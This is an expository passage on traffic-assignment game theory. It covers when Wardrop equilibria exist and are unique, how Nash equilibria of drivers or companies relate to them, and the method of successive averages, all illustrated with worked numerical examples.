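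These proofs treat travellers between the same two points as interchangeable. David Schmeidler dropped that assumption in 1973 and proved that an equilibrium exists for a continuum of players who may each have a different cost function. In general, the players may need to randomise, but if costs depend only on how many players choose each option, as in traffic, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. *Learning in Nonatomic Games, Part I* (Hadikhanloo, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) uses Schmeidler's description of the players for games in which all players share the same cost functions, and proves existence with either fixed-point theorem.

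### What a jump in the cost can do

All of these proofs need continuous cost functions, and without continuity an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose one unit of traffic chooses between Route A, which costs 0 up to a load of 1/2 and 2 above it, and Route B, which always costs 1. If at most half the traffic takes Route A, the rest uses Route B at a cost of 1 while Route A costs 0. If more than half takes Route A, those travellers have a cost of 2 while Route B costs 1. In both cases some travellers use the route with the higher cost, so there is no Wardrop equilibrium.

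The potential still has a minimum, at a load of 1/2 on Route A, but its slope jumps from −1 to +1 there, so the costs at that load need not satisfy Wardrop's condition. Kakutani's theorem does not apply either, because the graph of the best response is not closed. The best response is to put everyone on Route B at loads just above 1/2, but everyone on Route A at 1/2 itself.

Jumps like this can occur in practice when a congestion charge rises in steps, the case that motivated *Equilibria for Networks with Lower Semicontinuous Costs* (Bernstein and Smith, 1994). Full vehicles have the same effect. *Computing User Equilibria for Schedule-Based Transit Networks with Hard Vehicle Capacities* (Harks, Jäger and colleagues, 2024) describes two trains with room for one unit of passengers each, one arriving at 4.30 and the other at 6.00. If two units of passengers want to travel, half of them must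 take the later train, so no feasible flow puts everyone on the quickest connection.

Under Bernstein and Smith's test, which also settled the case of the full bridge, a flow is an equilibrium if no arbitrarily small group could lower its cost by switching routes, with the cost measured after the switch. With half the traffic on each road, travellers on Route A have cost 0 and no reason to leave. Travellers on Route B have cost 1, but any group that moved to Route A would push its load above 1/2 and raise the cost there to 2. The even split is therefore an equilibrium in this weaker sense, although the two roads have different costs. It is the only one, because with a smaller load on Route A, a small group from Route B could lower its cost by moving there, and with a larger load, travellers on Route A could lower their cost by leaving. Where costs are continuous, the test reduces to Wardrop's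 definition.

All this depends on Route A's cost at a load of exactly 1/2. Suppose it takes the upper value there, so that the cost is 0 only below 1/2. At the even split, travellers on Route A then have a cost of 2 and would do better on Route B, where the cost is 1. At any smaller load, a small enough group can switch from Route B to Route A and keep the load below 1/2, which lowers their cost from 1 to 0. So no equilibrium exists, even in the weaker sense. The problem comes from treating traffic as continuous, because there is then no largest load below 1/2. With 100 separate cars and a cost of 0 on Route A when fewer than 50 use it, 49 cars on Route A and 51 on Route B is an equilibrium.

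A nondecreasing cost that takes the lower value at each jump is lower semicontinuous. Correa and Stier-Moses remark that Wardrop equilibria still exist if costs are only lower semicontinuous, but the example with the lower value is a counterexample under the definition in their article. The remark is right only for a weaker kind of equilibrium. Besides the Bernstein–Smith definition, there is the "normal equilibrium", which de Palma and Nesterov proposed in *Optimization formulations and static equilibrium in congested transportation networks* and which exists under very general assumptions.

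Harks and colleagues prove the existence theorem for the weaker definition by approximation. They replace the cost that jumps with continuous costs that approach it from below, find a Wardrop equilibrium for each, and take a limit. In the example, the approximate cost of Route A rises from 0 at a load of 1/2 to 2 at a load of 1/2 + 1/n. Both roads cost 1 when the load on Route A is 1/2 + 1/(2n), which is 0.55 for n = 10 and 0.505 for n = 100, so the equilibria converge to the even split. The cost of 1 lies between the values of 0 and 2 on either side of the jump. *Computing all Wardrop Equilibria parametrized by the Flow Demand* (2018) generalizes this to a test for networks with one origin and one destination. A flow is an equilibrium in the weaker sense if each link can be given a price between its cost just below and just above the current load, so that the flow is an ordinary Wardrop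 equilibrium at those prices. At the even split, Route A has a price of 1 but a cost of 0, and the difference can be interpreted as a queue or a toll.

The original theorem of Bernstein and Smith requires lower semicontinuous and bounded costs, and also a regularity condition that trains violate. Suppose a passenger rides a full slow train for the whole journey. The passenger could instead take a faster train for the first part and then board the slow one, because the place they gave up would be free. The regularity condition does not account for that freed place. Harks and colleagues weakened the condition to allow for it and showed that an equilibrium always exists in timetabled networks of this kind. They then computed equilibria for the Hamburg S-Bahn and for long-distance trains in Switzerland.

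### Same loads, different routes

Suppose now that costs are continuous and separable, that no cost falls with load, and that there are two equilibria, x and z. Freeze the costs at x, and moving everyone to z saves nothing. Freeze them at z, and moving everyone to x saves nothing either. Adding the two inequalities gives

sum, over the links e, of (c_e(x_e) − c_e(z_e)) · (x_e − z_e) ≤ 0

Cost never falls as load rises, so the two brackets never have opposite signs and no term of the sum is negative. Since the sum is zero or less, every term must be zero. Each link therefore has the same cost in both equilibria, even if its load differs. Chen, Wang and Yu (2026) use this argument in *A Combinatorial Characterization of Immunity to the Strong Braess Paradox* to show that the travel time between any two points is the same in every equilibrium. They need this result because a statement such as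 "the new road made the journey fifteen minutes longer" makes sense only if each network has one equilibrium journey time.

If each cost also rises strictly with load, a road with the same cost in two equilibria must have the same load in both, so the equilibrium loads are unique. Otherwise they may not be. Suppose each of two motorways takes 40 minutes when at most 30 of the fifty travellers use it, and longer when more do. Every split from (20, 30) to (30, 20) is then an equilibrium. Wardrop's measurements on London streets suggest that this is realistic in light traffic. A planner could then predict the journey time exactly but the traffic on each road only roughly.

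Even strictly increasing costs do not settle who goes where. Let the fifty travel through two stages, each with its own copy of Route A and Route B, and with a village in between. The loads are 30 and 20 in both stages and everyone needs 80 minutes. But the 30 who took Route A in the first stage may be the same people who take it in the second, or only ten of them may be:

| First stage, then second stage | One equilibrium | Another | In proportion |
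|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 30 | 10 | 18 |
| A, then B | 0 | 20 | 12 |
| B, then A | 0 | 20 | 12 |
| B, then B | 20 | 0 | 8 |

Every mixture of the first two columns is also an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. The difference between them does not matter for the noise or the traffic on a given street, but Boyles and colleagues list questions where it does. Cars pollute more at the start of a trip, while the engine is cold, so an emissions forecast depends on how far the cars on a street have already come. Residents may also want to know whose traffic a new road would bring.

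Planners who need route flows therefore pick the most likely ones. Boyles and colleagues explain the idea with gas molecules in a box, which could all gather in the top half but hardly ever do, because far more arrangements spread them evenly. The same reasoning gives the last column in the two-stage example. Travellers' second-stage choices then don't depend on their first, and 60% of those on either road continue on Route A. According to the book, little or no research has tested this principle directly, but there is no generally accepted alternative.

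### Monotone costs

When links interact, the sum in the uniqueness proof may be negative even if the travel time on every road rises with its own traffic. Patil gives an example in which ten travellers on two roads have three equilibria: all on one road, all on the other, and five on each. Travel times of x_A + 2x_B minutes on Route A and x_B + 2x_A on Route B produce this pattern, because each car delays the other road twice as much as its own. With all ten on Route A, the trip takes 10 minutes and the empty Route B would take 20, so nobody switches. With five on each, both routes take 15 minutes, but if one traveller moves to Route A, it takes 14 minutes and Route B takes 16, so others will follow. Because the two roads delay each other equally, there is a potential, and the even split maximizes it.

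Costs are monotone if the sum is never negative for any two flows x and z, with each link's cost allowed to depend on all the loads. For monotone, continuous costs the equilibria form a convex set, so that any mixture of two equilibria is an equilibrium. Hadikhanloo and colleagues derive this from a second inequality, named after the mathematician George Minty. In terms of costs, it reads

sum, over the links e, of c_e(z) · (z_e − x_e) ≥ 0 for every feasible flow z

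The inequality now uses the costs at z, so it means that moving the traffic from any feasible flow z to x would not raise the total cost if the edge costs stayed as they are at z. If the costs are monotone, every equilibrium x satisfies this. With c_e(x) in place of c_e(z), the sum is nonnegative because x is an equilibrium, and by monotonicity, changing back to c_e(z) cannot decrease it. If the costs are continuous, letting z approach x proves the converse. For each fixed z the inequality is linear in x, so the feasible flows x that satisfy it for every z form a convex set. In the example with the jump, the even split satisfies Minty's inequality whichever value Route A takes at 1/2, because at every other flow travellers could lower their cost by switching towards that split. Neither version has a Wardrop equilibrium, however.

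If the sum is strictly positive whenever x and z differ, there is at most one equilibrium. Patil reports that Smith proved uniqueness under this condition and that Dafermos related it to the table of slopes, which records how much each link's cost rises with each link's load. The condition holds if the table is positive definite, which roughly means that a road's own traffic affects its cost more than traffic elsewhere does. The priority example meets the condition, since a traveller on Route A adds a full minute there and only half a minute to Route B, so (40, 10) is its only equilibrium. In the two-stage example, the costs are strictly monotone in the link loads but not in the route flows, so only the loads are unique.

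A stronger condition, strong monotonicity, requires the sum to be at least m times the sum of the squared differences between the loads in x and z, for some fixed m > 0. The excess cost of a flow is its total cost minus what the total would be if everyone had the lowest-cost option at current costs. Under strong monotonicity, the squared differences between a flow's loads and the equilibrium loads add up to at most the excess cost divided by m. In the original two-route example, m is 1. At (25, 25), the fifty people spend 2,000 minutes in total, and would spend 1,750 if they all had the faster route's current travel time. The bound is therefore 250, while the actual sum of squared differences is 5² + 5² = 50. The bound is loose, but it can be computed without knowing the equilibrium.

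Strong monotonicity also limits how much small errors in the cost functions can change the forecast loads. In *Zeroth-Order Stackelberg Control in Combinatorial Congestion Games*, Masiha, Elahi and colleagues (2026) prove that when a planner adjusts tolls or capacities, the equilibrium loads change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in those settings. The result requires separable costs whose slopes stay above some positive number and which vary smoothly with the settings. The response can have kinks where a route goes out of use. In the two-route example, each minute added to Route B's fixed time moves half a traveller to Route A. Once the fixed time reaches 60 minutes, Route B is empty and further delays there do not change the loads.

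*Topological Conditions for Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Networks* (Milchtaich, 2003) considers users whose costs on the same link differ, perhaps because congestion bothers some more than others. Depending on the shape of the network, there can also be several equilibria in this case, with different costs for the same user. Patil notes that models that follow traffic minute by minute may have several equilibria or none, and gives this as one reason to keep using the simpler models for planning.

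## How does the Nash equilibrium of separate players relate to the Wardrop equilibrium?

The proofs for continuous flows do not cover a game with fifty drivers as separate players, because each driver must take a single route. The Nash equilibria of such a game are still similar to Wardrop equilibria. In most cases the difference disappears as each player's share of the traffic shrinks, but increasing the number of players is not enough to guarantee that it disappears.

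### Drivers who each take one route

Rosenthal's potential, which guarantees players of equal size an equilibrium without randomising, replaces the area under each cost curve with a sum:

R = sum, over the links e, of c_e(1) + c_e(2) + … + c_e(n_e)

where n_e is the number of players on link e. Suppose one player switches from route P to route Q. Links on both routes keep their load. On each link that only P uses, the sum loses its last term, c_e(n_e), which is what the player was paying there. On each link that only Q uses, it gains the term c_e(n_e + 1), which is what the player pays after the switch. R therefore changes by exactly as much as that player's own cost. The Beckmann potential has this property only approximately, for small groups.

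A switch is an improving move if it lowers the cost of the player who makes it. Every improving move lowers R, so players who make such moves one at a time never return to an earlier arrangement. There are finitely many arrangements, so the moves must stop, and they can stop only at a Nash equilibrium. The argument works even if costs fall with load.

With all fifty drivers on Route A, the Rosenthal potential R is 1,775. The first driver to switch to Route B lowers R by 39, the second by 37, and the twentieth by 1. These reductions total 400, so R is 1,375 with 30 drivers on Route A and 20 on Route B. The Beckmann potential at this split is 1,350, which is lower by half a minute per driver. On Route A, for example, it measures the area under the cost curve as the cost rises from 10 to 40 minutes, while R adds 11, 12, 13 and so on up to 40. The difference between the potentials is 25 for every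 split of the fifty drivers, so the same split minimizes both.

The drivers have to switch routes one at a time, though. If all fifty leave Route A at once because Route B is empty, the trip on Route B takes each of them 70 minutes, and the next morning they all want to go back.

Unlike the Beckmann potential, R can have separate local minima even when costs rise with load. In the three-town example, R is 4 when everyone drives directly and 8 in the bad equilibrium. No driver can lower R from 8 by changing routes alone, so improving moves never lead out of the bad equilibrium.

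With 51 drivers, the two routes cannot take the same time. If 31 drivers take Route A and 20 take Route B, the journeys last 41 and 40 minutes. A driver who switches from Route A becomes the 21st on Route B and still takes 41 minutes, so nobody gains by switching. The split of 30 and 21, with journeys of 40 and 41 minutes, is an equilibrium for the same reason, and R is 1,416 at both. The 51st driver can also choose a route by tossing a coin every morning, which makes the average loads 30.5 and 20.5, the Wardrop equilibrium for a demand of 51.

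In general, a driver stays on route P if it takes no longer than route Q would with one more car on it. At a Nash equilibrium, the travel times of two routes in use can therefore differ by at most the delay one extra car adds. In the example, that delay is one minute. If 5,000 drivers used the same two roads and each delayed the others by a hundredth of a minute, it would be 0.6 seconds.

### Players of unequal size

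If some players take up more room than others, there may be no equilibrium without randomising. Suppose a lorry counts as two cars. Roads P1 and P2 each take 2x² minutes and roads Q1 and Q2 each take 9x, where x is the load. A car has to use either P1 and Q1 or P2 and Q2, and a lorry either P1 and Q2 or P2 and Q1. Whatever they choose, they share exactly one road:

| Shared road | Car's time | Lorry's time |
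|---|---|---|
| P1 or P2 | 18 + 9 = 27 | 18 + 18 = 36 |
| Q1 or Q2 | 2 + 27 = 29 | 8 + 27 = 35 |

The car does better if they share a P road, and the lorry does better if they share a Q road. Either driver can change the kind of road they share by switching, so one of them always wants to switch. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random with equal probabilities.

In *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games*, Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2020) cite a proof that a congestion game whose players have unequal weights always has an exact potential if all costs are straight lines. They cite another proof that no class of cost functions that includes any other kind can guarantee one. They also cite Monderer and Shapley's converse of Rosenthal's theorem, that every finite game with an exact potential is equivalent to a congestion game with players of equal weight.

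### Companies that divide their traffic

If a company that divides its traffic has x_i units on a link with load x, one more unit costs it

c(x) + x_i · c′(x)

which is the cost of the link plus the delay to the company's own traffic there. At a Nash equilibrium this sum is the same on all the routes a company uses, and no lower on any other. For each of the four freight companies it is 39 + 7.25 on Route A and 41 + 5.25 on Route B, or 46.25 on both. A continuum of travellers has only the first term, and a planner who wants the lowest total cost has x in place of x_i. A company with a large share of the traffic is therefore close to the planner, and one with a tiny share behaves almost like an individual traveller.

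Pigou's two roads, one of which always takes an hour while the other takes x hours, show the whole range. Let n equal companies share one unit of traffic. Each company uses both roads, so for each of them

x + x_i = 1

and every company puts x_i = 1 − x on the variable road. Adding up over the companies gives x = n(1 − x), so

x = n/(n + 1)

The total cost is x² + (1 − x), which comes to 1 − n/(n + 1)² hours.

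| Companies | Share of traffic on the variable road | Average journey in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 45 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 46.7 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 50.4 |
| 10 | 10/11 | 55.0 |
| 100 | 100/101 | 59.4 |
| Continuum | 1 | 60 |

A single company that routes all the traffic reaches the optimum, but when n companies share it, each takes into account only 1/n of the delay it causes. In the two-route example, the load on Route A is 30 − 5/(n + 1), which is 27.5 for one company and 29 for four, and approaches the Wardrop load of 30 as n grows.

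Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses (2009), in *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks*, proved that this holds on every network where equal companies share one origin and one destination, if costs are convex and increasing. With n companies, the equilibrium loads minimise

total cost + (n − 1) · Beckmann potential

With one company, the equilibrium minimizes the total cost. As the number of companies n grows, the potential outweighs the total cost in the function that the equilibrium minimizes, so the equilibrium approaches the Wardrop equilibrium, which minimizes the potential alone. The total cost at equilibrium never falls as n rises, and never exceeds the Wardrop cost. With straight-line costs, it is at most 4n²/((n + 1)(3n − 1)) times the optimum. This factor is 1 for one company, 16/15 for two and about 1.16 for four, and it tends to 4/3 as n grows. A network of two roads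 is enough to reach the bound.

The result depends on the companies sharing an origin and destination. In one counterexample, two groups with one unit of traffic each can use a common road that takes x hours when x units use it. The first group consists of independent travellers, who also have their own road that takes 1.9 hours. The second is a single company, whose own road takes 2.8 hours. At equilibrium, the company keeps a tenth of its traffic off the common road to speed up the rest, but independent travellers replace that traffic, and the common road takes 1.9 hours. Total travel time is 3.89 hours, compared with 3.80 if the company's drivers chose for themselves and 2.9 at the optimum. The company's travel time is 1.99 hours instead of 1.90. The ratio of total travel time to the optimum is 1.34, slightly above the maximum of 4/3 for a continuum.

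An equilibrium between companies exists as long as each company's cost is a convex function of its own traffic. The game generally has no potential, except in special cases such as straight-line costs or equal companies. It also has several equilibria on some networks. In *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank-Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games*, Harks (2026) determines how sharply cost functions may curve before several equilibria become possible.

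### When companies shrink

Haurie and Marcotte (1983), in *On the Relationship Between Nash-Cournot and Wardrop Equilibria*, were the first to prove a general limit theorem. In their model, each player serves one origin and one destination on a network with congestion, and demand at the destination may depend on the cost of getting there. If every player is replaced with n identical players who share the same total traffic, the total flow on the network approaches a Wardrop equilibrium as n grows.

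Their proof compares variational inequalities. With demand fixed, the one for the companies says that at equilibrium

sum, over companies i and links e, of (c_e(x_e) + x_ie · c_e′(x_e)) · (z_ie − x_ie) ≥ 0

for all feasible flows z_i of the companies, where x_ie is company i's traffic on link e. The c_e(x_e) terms add up to the inequality that defines a Wardrop equilibrium. The remaining terms each contain a factor x_ie, which cannot exceed the size of a single company, so they vanish as the companies shrink. In the two-route example, the excess cost is 42 minutes with four companies and about 4 minutes with 49.

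Jacquot and Wan (2018), in *Routing Game on Parallel Networks*, extended the theorem to players who differ, but only for parallel routes. Players may have different limits on how much traffic they can put on each route, or different preferred ways of dividing it. The intended applications include electricity use, where the routes are hours of the day and power costs more when many people use it at once. The paper gives explicit bounds on the distance between the two equilibria, which hold even when the Nash equilibrium is not unique. It also uses the result for computation. A continuum of people who all differ is hard to handle directly, but a game with finitely many groups can approximate it as closely as desired.

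All of this requires the largest player's share of the traffic to go to zero, and a growing number of players does not ensure that. Suppose one company has half of Pigou's traffic, and a growing number of ever smaller players divide the other half. The small players all take the variable road, since it takes less than an hour, and the company sends half of its vehicles there too. The load on that road is 3/4 however many small players there are. The small players' journeys last 45 minutes, while the company's average 52.5 minutes because half of its vehicles take the slow road, which keeps the variable road faster for everyone using it.

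Wan (2012) proved in *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games* that with parallel routes the limit in such cases is a composite equilibrium, in which the large companies play as in a Nash equilibrium and everyone else plays as in a Wardrop equilibrium. On these networks nobody is worse off than at the Wardrop equilibrium, and the independent travellers do at least as well as any company.

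Sometimes the large company does not change the total loads. If one company has 25 of the fifty travellers in the two-route example, it sends 12.5 each way. The independent travellers then divide as 17.5 and 7.5, so the loads are again 30 and 20. The company would like fewer vehicles on Route A, but an independent traveller replaces each one it moves. The company changes the loads only if it has more than 40 of the fifty travellers, because too few independent travellers then remain to offset its choices.

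The largest player's share of the traffic matters, not its absolute size. Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses describe a market with a total demand of K, in which K/ln K companies have ln K units each. As K grows, each company grows too, but its share, ln K/K, goes to zero, and the equilibrium's worst-case ratio to the optimum approaches that of a continuum of players.

### When drivers shrink

Drivers who must each take one route are harder to handle, because they may randomise, and the loads are then random too. Milchtaich had proved a limit theorem in 2000 for equilibria without randomising, among players of equal weight who each choose a single resource. Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues cover all equilibria and all congestion games with continuous costs that never fall with load. They make three assumptions about a sequence of games:

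- The number of players grows without limit.
- The largest weight goes to zero.
- The total weight of the players who have the same set of routes approaches a fixed demand.

The average loads in any sequence of Nash equilibria then get arbitrarily close to Wardrop equilibrium loads, and the random variation around these averages disappears. If every cost strictly increases with load, the loads converge to the unique Wardrop loads. This holds even when players have unequal weights and no equilibrium exists without randomising.

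The variation disappears because independent choices average out. The variance of the load on a link is at most one quarter of the product of the largest weight and the total demand. For the fifty drivers in their mixed equilibrium, that bound is 12.5 and the true variance is 12.0. Once the loads are nearly constant, each player's own weight hardly affects them, and the Nash condition becomes Wardrop's.

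The theorem has a version with an explicit error. If w is the largest weight, the typical (root-mean-square) distance between the random load on a link and its Wardrop load is at most θ√w. With straight-line costs,

θ = √(D/4) + √(2κDs/m)

where D is the total demand, κ the largest number of links in a route, s the steepest slope of any cost function and m the flattest. For the two-route example θ is 13.5. The fifty drivers in the mixed equilibrium are typically 3.5 away from the Wardrop load, so the bound is about four times too high. With 5,000 drivers of weight 1/100, both numbers are ten times smaller.

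The bound grows as the flattest slope m approaches zero, and one of their examples proves that the actual error can too. With numbers filled in, 2,650 drivers leave one town and 2,703 leave another for the same city. Each town has its own bypass and its own access road to a bridge that both towns share. Each bypass and access road takes 0.01 minutes for every driver using it, and the bridge takes one minute for every driver using it. In one Nash equilibrium, 25 drivers from the first town and one from the second use the bridge. In the Wardrop equilibrium, none from the first town and 26.5 from the second use it.

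In the Nash equilibrium, the second town's bypass takes 27.02 minutes and its route over the bridge takes only 26.01, but one more car would raise the bridge route to 27.02 as well, so nobody switches. Travellers too small to slow the bridge would save a minute by switching, so they would move. The bypass hardly gets faster as they leave, so they would keep moving until they had driven the first town's traffic off the bridge. Even with more than 5,000 drivers, then, the Wardrop flow is not a good forecast of who uses the bridge, although the total there, 26 or 26.5, is nearly right.

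The costs of equilibrium also converge under the same three conditions. The worst and best equilibria both approach the Wardrop cost, so the price of anarchy approaches that of the continuous game. With straight-line costs, the price of anarchy can be 5/2 for separate drivers but is at most 4/3 for a continuum, so the very bad equilibria must disappear as each driver's weight shrinks. In the three-town example, replacing each driver with two of half the weight is enough to eliminate the bad equilibrium, because a driver from U needs three minutes in that arrangement and the direct road would now take only 2.5.

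### Drivers who rarely turn up

A driver can also be unimportant because they rarely drive. Suppose 5,000 people live in the town, and each drives on a given morning with probability 1/100, independently of the others. About fifty cars are on the road, as before, and each still adds a full minute. But the number of cars varies from day to day, and nobody knows in advance who else will drive.

Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues let the number of players grow and the largest probability of driving go to zero, while the expected demand approaches a fixed value. The loads then do not settle down to constants. They approach Poisson distributions, which describe the number of events when many independent events are each unlikely. The averages of these distributions are again a Wardrop equilibrium, but for different costs. The cost of a link with average load x becomes

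E[c(1 + X)]

the expected cost when X, the number of other drivers, has a Poisson distribution with average x. The 1 stands for the driver's own car. The theorem requires costs that do not grow too fast, and all polynomials qualify.

In the two-route example, the new costs are 11 + x and 21 + x. The average loads are still 30 and 20, and a driver expects to take 41 minutes on either road. The two journey times usually differ on any one morning, because the load on Route A typically varies by 5 or 6 cars either way. If a road takes x² minutes, the new cost is x² + 3x + 1, so variation in traffic can also add to the expected journey time.

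The two limits can differ in whether selfish choices waste time. Take a version of Braess's network with one unit of traffic, in which the congestible roads take x hours and the fixed roads one hour. If the unit consists of very many tiny drivers, they all use the shortcut and need two hours, compared with 1.5 without it. If it consists of full-sized cars that each rarely turn up, nobody uses the shortcut, because a single car already needs an hour on a congestible road, as long as on a fixed one, and so saves nothing by taking the shortcut. In that case the equilibrium is also the best arrangement.

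In Pigou's network, the equilibrium can also be less efficient with full-sized cars than with tiny drivers. If the fixed road takes two hours, tiny drivers all take the variable road and arrive in one hour, which is optimal. Full-sized cars that each travel only rarely also all take the variable road, but their expected journey is two hours, and the expected total travel time is 8/7 of the optimum.

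The error in the Poisson limit is also at most a constant times the square root of the largest probability, provided that the slopes of the new costs stay above some positive number. In the two-route example, the error in the probability of any event is at most u + 10√u, where u is the probability of driving. At u = 1/100 this bound exceeds 1, so it gives no information. The approximation is still good if all 5,000 residents randomise in the same way, since the average load on Route A is then within about a thousandth of a car of 30.

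A Wardrop equilibrium predicts only the average number of vehicles on a road. The Poisson model also predicts how that number varies, and real traffic supports it to some extent. Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues plot the number of vehicles that passed one point on a Dublin road in ten-minute intervals on Thursday mornings over two years, and the counts roughly follow a Poisson distribution with the same average. They note that the fit is best when congestion is moderate.

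## How does the method of successive averages find an equilibrium that no formula gives?

When routes run side by side and their costs are straight lines, a little arithmetic gives the equilibrium. Wardrop worked out how much traffic would produce each possible journey time on two routes, and the same calculation works for any number of parallel routes. If everyone pays a common cost of m, a route costing a_i + b_i·x_i carries (m − a_i)/b_i travellers, or none if it would cost m or more even when empty. The equilibrium cost is the m that accounts for everybody:

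sum, over the routes i, of max(0, (m − a_i)/b_i) = demand

The left side is zero until m passes the lowest a_i and then rises without limit, so exactly one m solves the equation for each demand.

Nagurney (2019), in *The User-Optimized (U-O) Problem*, finds it in one pass through a sorted list. Put the routes in order of a_i, their cost when empty. Assume that only the first r of them carry traffic, and calculate

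m = (demand + sum of a_i/b_i) / (sum of 1/b_i)

with both sums over those r routes. If m is no higher than the empty cost of the next route in the list, stop. Otherwise let that route in and calculate again.

Suppose the fifty travellers get a third option, Route C, which takes 60 + x minutes. If everyone took Route A, the travel time m would be 60 minutes. Route B takes only 20 minutes when empty, so some travellers use it too. With both routes in use, m is (50 + 10 + 20)/2 = 40. Route C takes 60 minutes even when empty, so nobody uses it, and the split is still 30 on Route A and 20 on Route B. Equating the travel times on all three routes would give m = 46.7 and −13.3 travellers on Route C, which is impossible. Route C comes into use only when there are more than 90 travellers. With 120 travellers, Routes A, B and C carry 60, 50 and 10, and everyone needs 70 minutes.

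### Why this fails on a network

The sorted list works because parallel routes share no roads, so drivers always use the routes that are fastest when empty. This need not be true when routes share roads. In Braess's network with the shortcut, the route through both towns takes no time on empty roads, while the other two take 45 minutes each. Yet with 10,000 drivers, nobody uses the shortcut at equilibrium. Half the drivers go through each town and take 50 + 45 = 95 minutes, while the shortcut route would take 50 + 50 = 100 minutes.

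Without a sorted list, we can guess which routes carry traffic, equate their costs, solve, and check the answer. Boyles and colleagues teach this method for small examples. If the solution puts negative traffic on a route, we remove that route from the guess. If an unused route is cheaper than the used ones, we add it. But ten routes already allow 1,023 guesses, and street networks can have far more routes. On a square grid of 20 by 20 blocks, which has only 840 stretches of road, a driver crossing from one corner to the opposite corner has about 138 billion routes that never head away from the destination.

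Realistic cost curves make each guess harder to check. A common one, from the US Bureau of Public Roads, raises the ratio of load to capacity to the fourth power. Boyles and colleagues give an example with 7,000 vehicles and two roads, which take

20 · (1 + 0.15 · (x/4,400)⁴) and 10 · (1 + 0.15 · (x/2,200)⁴)

minutes. Even for two roads they use a numerical equation solver, which puts 3,376 vehicles on the first road and 3,624 on the second, at 21 minutes each. Some models have no equation to solve at all. A simulation that moves individual cars through traffic lights can report how long each road took under a given load, but nobody can write down its cost function.

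### Sending everyone to the cheapest route

Even on a large network, a computer can easily find the lowest-cost routes at current costs. The simplest idea is to send everyone along those routes, update the costs, and repeat. In the two-route example this never settles, because all fifty move from Route A to Route B and back again. Starting from an even split only delays the swing by one step. Starting at the equilibrium fails too, because the two routes tie there and a computer that picks one of them for everybody puts all fifty on the same route again.

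Boyles and colleagues use the same example to consider the opposite extreme, moving one traveller at a time. From (50, 0) this reaches the equilibrium after 20 moves, but it would be impractical for a city. They note that cycles are easy to spot with two roads and much harder to spot with millions of origin-destination pairs. The difficulty is deciding how much traffic to move at each step.

### The algorithm

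The method of successive averages moves a share of the traffic that shrinks on a fixed schedule, however far away the equilibrium is. The steps are:

1. Load the network. Find the cheapest route between each pair of points on empty roads and put all of that pair's demand on it. This gives the first flow, x_1.
2. Recompute the cost of every link at its load in the current flow, x_k.
3. Find the cheapest routes at those costs and put all the demand on them, which gives the best response, y_k.
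4. Test how far x_k is from equilibrium, and stop if it is close enough.
5. Otherwise average the two flows, x_(k+1) = x_k + (y_k − x_k)/(k + 1), raise k by one and go back to step 2.

Step 3 does not require a list of routes. *Method of Successive Averages*, a set of lecture slides from the Indian Institute of Science (IISc), uses Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the fastest route from one origin to every junction. The algorithm fixes the junctions' travel times in order, nearest first. Since no link takes negative time, going through a farther junction cannot be a quicker way to the nearest remaining one, so the nearest junction's time is final. The algorithm then checks whether the links leaving that junction offer a faster way to its neighbours, and moves on to the next nearest. On the 20-by-20 grid, it processes 441 junctions instead of 138 billion routes.

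The method averages the flows link by link, so the computer needs to store only each link's current load and its load in the best response. The memory required therefore grows with the number of links rather than the number of routes. Boyles and colleagues note that methods of this kind were the first that planners used, when memory was expensive, and are simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. An average of two feasible flows is always feasible, because both serve the whole demand and neither has negative traffic anywhere.

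By hand, the two-route example runs as follows:

| Step k | Flow x_k on A and B | Minutes on A and B | Best response y_k | Excess cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50, 0 | 60, 20 | 0, 50 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 25, 25 | 35, 45 | 50, 0 | 250 |
| 3 | 33.3, 16.7 | 43.3, 36.7 | 0, 50 | 222 |
| 4 | 25, 25 | 35, 45 | 50, 0 | 250 |
| 5 | 30, 20 | 40, 40 | any | 0 |

After the second step, for instance, a third of the travellers on Route B move to Route A, raising Route A's load from 25 to 33.3. Then a quarter of Route A's travellers move back, which is too many and returns the flow to (25, 25). The next move is smaller and happens to end exactly at the equilibrium. Route C would not change these steps. It always takes at least 60 minutes, while the faster of the other two never takes more than 40, so no best response includes it.

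The run reaches the equilibrium exactly only by luck. With 51 travellers, the equilibrium has 30.5 of them on Route A, and the method cannot produce that load before step 102. The flow also leaves the equilibrium if the computer continues. If it breaks the tie in favour of Route A, the next loads on Route A are 33.3, 28.6, 31.3 and 27.8 before the load returns to 30 at step 10. Some steps move the flow further from equilibrium, as the fourth does in the table, so convergence needs a proof. Powell and Sheffi published one in 1982.

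### An average of best responses

The name of the method comes from a simple identity. Multiplying the rule in step 5 by k + 1 gives

(k + 1) · x_(k+1) = k · x_k + y_k

So k·x_k is a running total, and each step adds the latest best response to it. The total starts with the first loading, which is the best response to empty roads and can be called y_0. After k flows it contains k best responses, and therefore

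x_k = (y_0 + y_1 + … + y_(k−1)) / k

The current flow is the average of all the best responses so far. In the table, the first five best responses put everyone on Routes A, B, A, B and A in turn. Three of the five are on Route A, so the fifth flow has three-fifths of the travellers there, which is 30. The averaging also explains why 51 travellers need 102 steps. The share on Route A at step k is always a whole number divided by k, and the equilibrium share is 61/102 in lowest terms, so the flow cannot match it exactly before step 102.

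Game theorists know this procedure as fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the average of the others' past choices. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes it as a simple change to the rule of responding to the opponent's last move. George Brown proposed it in 1951, and Julia Robinson proved that year that it works for two players whose interests are exactly opposed. As *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) states the theorem, the average strategies approach a solution because the amount an opponent could gain by exploiting them goes to zero. Robinson's proof does not apply to travellers choosing roads, because they are not in a two-player game of pure conflict.

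Hadikhanloo and colleagues define fictitious play for a continuum of players and obtain the same recursion, including the factor of 1/(k + 1). A flow that the recursion does not change is a best response to itself, so it is an equilibrium. *Beyond Nominal Equilibria* (2026) uses the same averaging for several large populations whose members dislike risk.

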